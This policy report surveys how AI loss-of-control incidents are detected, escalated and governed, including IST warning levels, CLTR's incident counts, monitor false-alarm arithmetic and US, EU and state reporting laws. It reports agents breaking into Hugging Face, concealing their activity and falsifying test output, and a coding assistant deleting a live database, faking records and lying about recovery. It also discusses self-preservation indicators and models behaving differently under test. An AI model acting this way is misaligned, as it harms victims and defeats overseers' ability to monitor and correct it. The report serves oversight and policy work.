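Processor records would have done little to expose the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were running on machines that OpenAI had assigned to the test. Their use of computing power was authorised, even though their actions were not. Network records are more promising, since unusual data leaving a test system alerted AISI. A national plan that relied on detecting very large computing jobs would miss an agent that did damage with a small job.

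### Victims, insiders and volunteers

A victim can detect an intrusion without the developer's help, as Hugging Face did with its own AI defences, but it has to guess the cause from the effects it sees.

The German wiki had no such defences. Business Today (2026) reported that the wiki's moderator noticed spam on 2 June, and spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages by hand. That was the first day of the incident, but the moderator did not know the spam was part of one. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, identified the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. They told Reuters they had found more than 15,000 edits.

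Volunteers then used an AI agent to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. They found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds were small, many were not independently confirmed, and the volunteers could not trace most of the new sites to any company. Still, a government cyber agency could run the same kind of search and would have the authority to ask developers whose agents they were.

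Employees know things that no monitor records, such as whether a manager dismissed an alarm. Newport writes in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that an OpenAI employee admitted other troubling incidents had preceded the July attack. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a report by the think tank IAPS, cites media reports that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to something similar. Both accounts became public after the attack. Whistleblowers are good at exposing what a company has hidden, but a plan can't count on one coming forward during an emergency.

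### IST's indicators and warning levels

These sources produce scattered evidence, and officials need a way to assess it as a whole. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology proposed using "indications and warning", a method that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments.

An indicator is a behaviour that analysts decide in advance to watch for because it could signal progress towards loss of control. An indication is documented evidence, including evidence from laboratory experiments, that the behaviour has occurred. For example, "unauthorised resource acquisition" is an indicator, and a log showing an agent using a stolen password is an indication. IST chose seven indicators and, for five of them, described traces that might reveal them.

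| Indicator | What the AI does | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursues misaligned goals while appearing to comply | Missing or inconsistent reasoning records, invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight, sometimes with other AI systems | None given |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs by misstatement or omission | Answers that differ between tests and real use, or between users |
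| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | None given |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, permissions or human help beyond its limits | Unexpected network connections, unusual permission requests, data leaving the system |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a wrong goal that training failed to expose | Failure in new settings, goals achieved by harmful means |
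| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually loses its safe behaviour | Unlogged changes to the model or its parameters |

Resource acquisition is the easiest of these for an outsider to notice, because it affects other people's computers. This may be partly why it was the indicator common to all the summer cases. Scheming could also have occurred, but only someone with the transcripts would know.

The indications feed into a scale from 0 to 5. "Production" here means real use, as opposed to research or testing.

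| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated or sporadic production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across production incidents, two or more indicators in the same system, or growing frequency and sophistication |
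| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or behaviour that actively undermines safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised and harm at scale, or an AI pursuing misaligned goals with cascading effects on other systems |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most to responders. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Verma, one of the scale's designers, explained that it depends on whether the situation can be reversed. People can still correct course at Level 3 but may be starting to lose that ability at Level 4.

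### Do the levels separate serious from trivial events?

IST placed the summer cases at Level 2 because the agents had reached production systems and the cases shared one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

IST's criteria would support almost any level from 1 to 4. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler stressed that none of the incidents arose in ordinary commercial deployment, which suggests Level 1. A condition for Level 3 is two indicators in the same system, and IST found resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation in the OpenAI case. A condition for Level 4 is three indicators in a single case, and IST found resource acquisition, deception and manipulation in the worst AISI case. The AISI agent had also edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which almost certainly counts as concealment.

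In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide this, and wrongly told its user that the data could not be restored. The Institute for Security and Technology calls such incidents "seemingly minor" and says this one was quickly contained, but also links the behaviour to deception, self-preservation and scheming. With those three indicators, plus concealment and measurable harm, this smaller incident could rank above the Hugging Face intrusion.

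IST's main description of Level 4 is ambiguous, and it may mean that all the conditions must apply together. The database case would then not count as Level 4. But a single well-hidden agent that did enormous damage might not count either, because one agent is not "widespread".

The underlying problem is that the scale measures both how worrying AI behaviour has become in general and how bad a particular event is. Two of the systems IST modelled it on, Britain's terrorism threat levels and the US military's DEFCON, describe only the general situation. The scale could do the same in a periodic briefing for ministers. A duty officer should not use it to decide whether to wake a minister. Verma's question about reversibility is a much better guide to that decision, as are what the agent can reach and whether it is still running.

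### Counting incidents from public posts

The UK's CLTR has tried to measure the general trend with its Loss of Control Observatory, which it set up in February 2026 with AISI funding. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains the method. The researchers collected posts on X that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap AI model discarded the obviously irrelevant posts, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. The researchers kept posts scoring at least 5 and merged reports of the same event.

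Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, this process reduced 3,391,950 posts to 183,420, then to 895, and finally to 698 separate incidents. In a check on 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly more closely than the experts agreed with each other.

The count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase that CLTR reported as "fivefold". The number of posts passing the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion of scheming does not explain the increase in incidents, but more use of agents might. The researchers did not know how many agent sessions the posts came from, so the number of incidents per session could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

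Most of the incidents were also fairly weak. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, meaning the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there was some doubt about credibility. None scored 9. The only one to score 8 involved an agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, then published a blog post shaming the volunteer who rejected it. The researchers found no catastrophic incidents.

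CLTR later counted 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, and its 28 August report put the total for 2026 so far at 1,664, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The July count was nearly double June's but slightly below the 319 counted in the month to 12 March, so the figures do not show a steady climb. The publicity around Hugging Face may have prompted more people to post in late July.

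The observatory believes it undercounts incidents, and it is probably right. As Eastern Eye explains, an incident is counted only if someone notices it, recognises that it matters and posts about it on X, and most of the people who do so are software developers. A hospital administrator whose scheduling agent misbehaves is unlikely to post a screenshot. An incident that an agent successfully hides will never appear in the count. Other errors inflate the count, because people exaggerate and screenshots can be fake.

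Incident counts differ widely between sources. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the AI Incident Database, which covers every kind of harm from AI, added 148 entries between May and July. CLTR recorded 464 incidents in June and July alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that databases built on news reports miss technical incidents in which nobody died and can take weeks to add a case, whereas public posts could provide a signal within minutes. They compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report side effects from medicines. The comparison seems about right, since a cluster of reports is a good reason to investigate even though no single report proves much.

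### False alarms

Even an excellent monitor produces mostly false alarms when real incidents are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people run 10 million agent sessions a day and 10 of them are genuine incidents. A monitor that detects 99% of genuine incidents and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions would detect about 10 incidents a day and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

- Genuine alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 a day
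- False alerts: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 a day
- Share of alerts that are genuine: 9.9 ÷ 10,010 ≈ 0.1%

About one alert in a thousand is real. At ten minutes each, checking the roughly 10,000 alerts a day would take more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. Raising the detection rate to 100% would find one more incident every ten days, while cutting the false-alarm rate by nine-tenths would eliminate 9,000 alerts a day.

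Verification is already a burden. Writing in *AI* in September, Parekh (2026) quoted an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. CLTR's figures show the same pattern. Its second model kept fewer than 1 in 200 of the posts that the first had passed. The researchers had deliberately made the first filter loose and relied on the second to remove false positives.

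Developers could do the same. In the illustration, suppose a slower second monitor confirms 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones. Staff would then have about 100 false alerts and 9 real ones to examine each day, which a small team could manage. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. If both monitors rely on a record that an agent has falsified, the second adds little.

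False alarms also limit the use of automatic shutdown. If any alert could switch off the whole model, it would go down about every nine seconds. Pausing only the flagged session and cutting its network access is far more reasonable. This would interrupt about a thousand harmless sessions for every real incident, but only one in a thousand of all sessions, and staff could restart them.

Incidents are more common in tests of hacking ability. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The same hypothetical monitor would have raised about ten genuine alerts and probably no false ones. Developers therefore have little excuse for not stopping such tests automatically when an alert is raised, especially if they have switched the safety filters off.

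### Models that behave differently under test

Some models can tell when they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research evaluated models including o3 and o4-mini, and found that their written reasoning often showed awareness of the evaluation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, this awareness reduced covert behaviour. A model may therefore do well partly because it recognises the test.

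A model can also mistake a real environment for a test. Claude Mythos 5 took the real internet for a staged environment and published its malicious package, so convincing a model that everything is a test would not make it safe.

One response is to make tests more realistic. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini models on coding tasks inside the company's actual alignment research code, with opportunities to misbehave. The models rarely noticed that they were being tested, and they did not scheme unprompted. They sometimes schemed when the researchers gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to act more independently. These results are reassuring about those models in that setting, but a customer could easily write a prompt that encourages independence.

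Making tests more realistic does little to help detect rare behaviour. If one session in a million goes wrong, as in the illustration above, a developer could run 100,000 perfectly realistic tests and still have about a 90% chance of never seeing the problem. This strongly supports IST's other recommendation, to keep monitoring models continuously after release.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model is not in a position to monitor it continuously. People can also modify such models, as Somani and colleagues note, so the version that causes an incident may not be one that anybody tested. If the model runs on rented machines, the cloud provider still has billing and network records, but there are no such records when it runs on privately owned hardware.

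The remaining sources of evidence are victims and the public. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that their approach requires no cooperation from AI companies, and they suggest extending it to indirect signs, such as market manipulation by agents that are accumulating money. The approach could help detect agents run by careless users, who might post about an agent they can no longer control. Criminals would not post about theirs, and the first sign of such an agent would probably be an intrusion at an organisation that did not know an AI was involved. Investigators could link that intrusion to others only if several victims reported to the same place, in enough detail to compare.

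## Reporting and escalation: when an incident becomes a national emergency

Reports are useful only if they reach someone with the authority to act. A warning from an engineer has to pass through the company's incident team, its executives and lawyers, a government office and probably a security agency before it gets to a president or prime minister. At each step, someone can decide that it isn't serious enough to pass on.

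### Where warnings stall

OpenAI's early warnings stalled inside the company, most clearly on 27 June, when on-call staff let the test continue despite an alarm.

Yet OpenAI reports that it told JFrog, which makes the software for its shared server, about the flaw on 6 July, the day after responders found that agents had taken over the server. Software companies have reported flaws this way for decades, so the staff knew whom to tell. OpenAI describes no similar routine for reporting the agents' behaviour, and in August it was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing.

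Legal review is also likely to delay reporting. Reporting duties usually depend on a legal definition, so engineers must work out whether the model was involved, and lawyers must then decide whether the event fits the definition. Lawyers also have reason to be cautious, since OpenAI's disclosure in July led to a subpoena from Alabama.

A warning can also reach the wrong part of government. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. A police force could easily treat such a report as an ordinary hacking case, and the government's AI specialists might never see it. Chatham House recommends using existing channels to connect technical experts with policymakers, because improvising everything in an AI crisis would probably take too long.

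An engineer whose managers dismiss a warning may be able to report it to someone else. California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects some employees who report dangers, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. But according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, amendments removed contractors from these protections. This gap is significant because an outside company built the evaluations in which all four of Anthropic's incidents happened.

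### RAND's findings

A year before the Hugging Face intrusion, Somani and colleagues identified many of these weaknesses. They found that governments and companies had no common framework for analysing loss-of-control risks. Experts did not agree on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control, how safeguards might interact with those capabilities, or which warning signs were best. Researchers had already seen early signs of deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication in advanced models.

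RAND's central finding was that companies' published safety frameworks took no consistent approach to escalation, and that there was no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without one, a company may hold off calling the government until it is certain, while the government waits for the call.

The findings on containment make this delay more worrying, because containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Firewalls, malware detection and other ordinary security tools are essential but may not be enough.

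The recommendations cover all three stages:

| Stage | Developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Develop standard benchmarks and make them more reliable | Agree on a definition and detection criteria with developers; share information and track computing power |
| Escalation | Write clear escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly | Consider mandatory reporting; create disclosure channels and protect whistleblowers; coordinate across sectors and countries |
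| Containment | Prepare rapid, flexible measures and research better ones; build validated safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | Help protect model parameters and algorithms from theft; encourage strong safety cultures and secure design |

These proposals are sensible, and a rehearsed protocol might well have changed the decision on 27 June. But RAND asked governments only to "consider" mandatory reporting and left them to work out the emergency threshold.

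### Reporting any event that weakens a safety claim

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) suggests a way to settle in advance what a company must report. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose a national security risk. Each broad claim in the case would be supported by narrower claims, and those by evidence. For example, a developer might claim that its model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it cannot help a non-specialist find and exploit security flaws. The evidence might be an experiment in which novices did no better with the model than without it.

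An incident is then "any event which weakens a claim" in the case. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, perhaps through a phone line staffed day and night. The first report would briefly describe the event, its effects and the developer's response. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment, investigate the cause and require safety improvements.

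Ortega argues mainly that a national security case would make decisions faster. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" certain serious harms. An on-call team might learn that someone will use its model to help flood a water plant's computers with traffic, but have nobody who knows whether that would endanger the water supply. With a national security case, the team could check the event against claims the company has already written down.

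The proposal also draws on rules in industries that report near-misses. American nuclear plants must notify their regulator within one to 24 hours of discovering an incident, depending on its severity. In 2024 one operator reported that a secondary containment facility had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested the reactor would melt down. Laboratories must report within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, even if nobody falls ill.

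Ortega's scheme covers models only after public release, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's research model, though Ortega notes that developers could also write cases for internal use. The scheme would also give developers an incentive to make as few claims as possible, so Ortega suggests letting the agency review each case and insist on certain broad claims.

A bigger problem is that Ortega sets no standard for how much an event must weaken a claim. Almost any odd behaviour is slight evidence against a claim that a model is safe, so an agency could receive far more reports than it could read. Narrow claims would help. If OpenAI had claimed that agents in its sandbox could not reach the internet, the events of 26 May would have disproved that claim, and nobody would have had to argue about potential harm.

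Even then, the scheme only determines when a company must call the government. The agency would still have to decide whether the reported incident was an emergency.

### What the law requires

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. LawAI found in January 2026 that OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to qualify. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

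- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's parameters without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The Act defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One of those kinds is a model evading its developer's or user's control.
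- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone suffers harm. The California Assembly analysis shows that this was deliberate, since amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm.

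The law did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". A lawyer could dispute this, because some agents falsified passages to fool the automated scorer in a test designed to elicit hacking rather than deception. But the lawyer would also have to show that this deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

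New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition covers the same four categories, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's reporting period also begins earlier. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, it begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

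The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, sets specific deadlines for these reports. Article 73 of the Act separately covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff.

| Rule | What a company must report | Who receives it | Deadline |
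|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief |
| Both states, urgent cases | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours from discovery |
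| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | National market surveillance authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread violations of fundamental rights, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |

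The EU's five-day category fits the Hugging Face intrusion best. But the Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and this exemption probably covers OpenAI's research model. It is harder to apply to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI also offered to customers.

The American 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it does not cover most near-misses. The developer also chooses which authority to tell, so two companies with similar emergencies might contact different police forces.

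The American reports would also give an official very little information. Both states ask for the date of the event, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Neither list includes whether the agent is still running or what systems it can reach. Developers can add these details, but in an emergency it would be better to ask for them.

After that, officials decide whether to pass a report on. California's emergency office may send it to the governor or the federal government, but the law does not require it to. New York's office has similar discretion. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, which protects sensitive details but makes other potential victims less likely to hear of the danger.

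Both states do require large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous model before its release, but they are too infrequent to serve as an alarm.

Because of the escapes, OpenAI now supports a broader law. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted the law to define serious incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, but probably not an agent that took over OpenAI's own server or used false identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code.

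In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The gap was still a concern in November, when *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, concluded that California would need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also noted that Illinois had adopted a similar framework, so the weaknesses of California's definition could spread.

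### Would a report have arrived in time?

The answer depends more on when the company's reporting period starts than on how long it lasts. Dubach dates the start of the four-and-a-half-day attack to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the agents' entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July.

The table shows when a report would have been due under each deadline, assuming the event was reportable and the company used all the time available.

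| Deadline | Clock starts with the alarm on 27 June | Clock starts with the attack on 9 July | Clock starts when OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 28 June | 10 July | 21 July |
| 2 days | 29 June | 11 July | 22 July |
| 72 hours | 30 June | 12 July | 23 July |
| 5 days | 2 July | 14 July | 25 July |
| 15 days | 12 July | 24 July | 4 August |

If OpenAI had noticed the attack as soon as it began, a 24-hour report would have arrived before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. A 72-hour report would have arrived while they were inside, leaving about a day and a half to act. The five-day report would have arrived about half a day too late to act, and California's would have come three days after OpenAI told the public.

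OpenAI did not connect its agents to the intrusion until a week after Hugging Face had cut them off, so a reporting deadline that started at that discovery could not have helped Hugging Face. A prompt report could still have helped others, since the agents had used accounts on four other services.

The 27 June column shows that if that day's alarm had been reportable, every deadline of up to five days would have expired before the attack, and California's 15-day deadline would have expired during it. Lawmakers could therefore gain more by making near-misses reportable than by cutting the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 24.

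A report on 28 June would not have stopped the attack by itself. Nobody knew then that Hugging Face would be the target. An official would have had to recognise the danger and persuade OpenAI to stop the test, when its staff had just decided that stopping was unnecessary.

### What a threshold could measure

Britain's severity scale for cyber incidents is a useful model because it specifies who takes charge at each level. Its six categories run from attacks on individuals, which local police handle, to a "national cyber emergency", in which ministers lead. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 204 of the 429 incidents in the National Cyber Security Centre's 2025 review fell into the top three categories, which count as "nationally significant". An incident can therefore warrant a national agency's involvement without requiring the prime minister's attention.

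The British categories mainly measure harm. Harm is easy to explain to the public and hard for a company to dispute, but it often becomes clear too late. The scale partly allows for this, since an incident can reach the third category by posing a considerable risk to essential services before it disrupts them. Any version for AI incidents should also count such risks.

An agent's spread can be visible earlier. An agent that has entered several organisations is harder to contain than one in a single laboratory, and more people need a warning with each new victim. But a threshold based on spread works only if someone knows who all the victims are, and for a week Hugging Face and OpenAI each had half the evidence.

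Companies already use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, and METR's original 2024 study found capability thresholds in every policy it examined. These thresholds make poor emergency triggers because a highly capable model that is behaving as it should is not an emergency. Capability should instead affect how seriously responders treat an escape, since a more capable model could do more damage in the same time.

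The most direct measure of lost control is whether the company can still shut the AI system down, and responders can test this quickly. A successful test can still mislead them, as when OpenAI found one more version of its research model after reporting that the whole family had been shut down. Responders should therefore ask whether the company can show that every copy has stopped.

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* sets out a framework of eight criteria. The first are whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident falls outside the framework, as military uses do. A few conditions then trigger escalation immediately, before anyone confirms harm, including theft of a model's parameters, AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and loss of developer control. The reasoning is that there is little time to intervene in these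 cases and nobody can see the whole path to harm.

This seems right in principle, but "loss of developer control" needs a precise definition. If it includes any agent that leaves its sandbox, the OpenAI escape should have triggered an international response, but none of the known 2026 cases would qualify if it means that the developer cannot stop the agent.

A national scale with several steps could avoid this. A company could handle an escape it had stopped inside its own network, but would still have to report it. The national cyber agency would take over once an agent had entered someone else's systems, or if the company could not confirm within a few hours that every copy had stopped. Ministers would become involved if shutdown failed or essential services were at risk. On this scale, the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone to the cyber agency and probably no higher.

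The time limit matters because people who are unsure about a warning otherwise tend to wait. Governments could require companies to follow a version of OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts, so that a warning nobody can explain is escalated by default.

### Acting too early or too late

The right moment to act depends on what the action costs. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *C* the cost of acting on a false one, and *L* the loss that acting would prevent if the alert is real. Acting is worthwhile on average when the expected saving exceeds the expected waste:

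p × L > (1 − p) × C, which gives p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose, hypothetically, that a call to the national cyber agency costs $1,000 in staff time and would prevent $10 million of damage in a real incident. The call is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real is above 1 in 10,000. Closing a group of data centres might cost $500 million and prevent $1 billion of damage, so officials should want that chance to be above one in two before closing them.

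A single threshold for the whole response would therefore be a mistake, because it would make companies too slow to report incidents or governments too quick to shut systems down. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that participants also wanted officials to agree on escalation thresholds in advance. The Institute for Security and Technology intends its warning levels to help organisations agree on responses before an incident becomes critical.

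The formula doesn't account for repeated false alarms making an agency's staff less attentive. Companies may also look less carefully for incidents if every report leads to a subpoena. Both problems are reasons to keep the first report short and confidential, and not to treat it as an admission of fault.

Acting late can remove options. Ortega recalls that the authorities evacuated the town nearest Chernobyl 36 hours after the accident, when residents had already been exposed to radiation. An AI that was copying itself could similarly spread from one machine to thousands while officials waited for better evidence. The case for early action is strongest when responders can easily reverse it, as with halting trading on a stock exchange or disconnecting one test environment for an hour. It is weaker for measures that are harder to reverse, such as cutting off a hospital's computers.

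Officials also need a threshold for ending an emergency response. If they had ended one on 23 July because OpenAI had reported that its models were shut down, they would have stopped six days before the company found the remaining version.

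## Who would take charge in the United States

If a warning leaves the company in time, someone in the federal government has to receive it, decide how to respond and have the authority to carry out that decision. In late 2026 it was unclear who that would be. Several bodies shared the work, but none had publicly taken charge of directing a response, and Congress had written most of the relevant laws long before AI agents were a concern.

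### The 2024 proposal

In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues made the first detailed proposal for filling this gap. They borrowed their method from fields such as counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials have to prepare without knowing when a threat will arrive or what it will look like. They wrote a scenario for each of three threats, then asked how the government would find out about it and what it could do.

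In the loss-of-control story, a leading company uses its newest model to do AI research. The previous model had made research two or three times faster, and the new one makes it about ten times faster. The safety team asks for a pause, but the executives refuse because they fear a less careful competitor will get ahead. Before long, the model is designing much of the security meant to contain it, and staff can't reliably check whether its ideas work. A few worried employees could warn the government, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

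Wasil and colleagues want the government to step in before a model becomes uncontrollable. In the first 48 hours, the government would halt the model's development, secure its parameters against theft, and bring AI and national security experts together. Later, it might take over the most dangerous research and seek an agreement with China.

In the second story, a foreign state steals a similar model's parameters, probably with an insider's help, and runs the model without adequate safeguards. In the third, a company releases an open-weight model, and within months someone finds a cheap way around the protections that stopped it from helping with biological weapons. The advice for both is almost entirely about prevention, because nobody can recall parameters once they are out. That is realistic, but it leaves a duty officer with little to do if prevention fails.

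The stories exposed gaps at every stage. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report the results of their safety tests, but not anything alarming they noticed outside a formal test. A junior official who did receive a warning might not know where to send it. A senior official might not see the danger, especially if the warning was only that a model had become very good at AI research. Even an official who understood the warning would have few plans to follow.

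The July attack on Hugging Face was very different from the first story, but it confirmed the worry that people might misjudge a warning. If on-call staff at an AI company could misjudge the June alarm, an official with a general background would probably have done no better.

Wasil and colleagues' main proposal was an AI emergency preparedness office, modelled on the White House pandemic office created after COVID-19. It would forecast dangerous capabilities, stay in regular contact with developers, write response plans and alert the president in an emergency. A plan would take effect when a "red line" agreed in advance was crossed. The plans could be short, with a flowchart, phone numbers for people at AI companies and computing providers, and the most important first steps. They would be based on the Department of Transportation's guidebook for chemical spills and similar accidents.

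The government has since adopted parts of this, mostly in weaker forms.

| Proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular interviews with developers' staff, and inspectors inside companies | Voluntary testing agreements only |
| A hotline with trained staff | A White House task force is planning a reporting system for companies |
| An emergency preparedness office | The task force covers some of the same ground, but has announced no role in directing a response |
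| Red lines that trigger a plan | The NSA sets a threshold for cyber capability, which triggers voluntary early access for the government |
| Response plans for specific scenarios | Voluntary practices for companies, from October 2026 |
| Regular drills | CISA held its first AI exercise with industry in June 2024 |
| A clear division of responsibility | A June 2026 order divides up some of the cyber work |

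The federal government lost one source of information in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order and with it the requirement that developers report their test results. State laws also require reports, but those go to state offices.

### Three capacities

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was written for an administration that disliked regulation. It argues that preparing for accidents would protect innovation, since the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear power back by decades. It also points out how much the government depends on companies, as the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and private firms own almost 94% of that.

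The report recommends that the government build three capacities. The first is situational awareness, knowing what new models can do and what that implies for national security. The second is policy agility, the ability to change rules quickly when a risk becomes real. The third is incident response, the ability to contain the damage when something goes wrong. Each should help the others. For example, officials who have handled an incident will know better what to look for and which rules to change.

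To improve awareness, Egan and colleagues wanted the government to make NIST's AI centre, then called CAISI, the lead agency for AI risks and fund it properly. They also wanted a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements proved inadequate. To make the government more agile, they proposed a working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council to prepare contingency plans. Their proposals for incident response included regular exercises with companies, a formal review after each incident, and talks with other countries, including adversaries, about how to respond during an incident.

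The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already called for NIST to work with industry on standards and tools for incident response teams, including portable "fly-away kits". It also called for CISA to add AI to its playbooks for cyber incidents, and for a new centre through which companies and agencies could share information about AI security threats. Egan and colleagues thought this was a good foundation but only a high-level blueprint that left open who would carry it out and with what authority.

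Those questions matter more for loss of control than for ordinary hacking. CISA wrote its playbooks mainly for federal agencies whose own computers come under attack, and updating them would not give anyone the authority to order a developer to stop a test.

I'm also doubtful that a centre inside a standards agency could lead in an emergency.

 It could judge how dangerous a model was, but it would struggle to give instructions to the FBI or the NSA.

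### Who can do what

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael lead it with him. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations.

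Trump did not say what powers the group would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out. A president can give a task force only those powers over private companies that Congress has granted. The group's members can use the authority they already have in their jobs, and they have unusually good access to the president.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which probably covers loss of control.

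*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the group's leaders warning companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The group's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Participants in the October meeting discussed no new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the leaders' warning.

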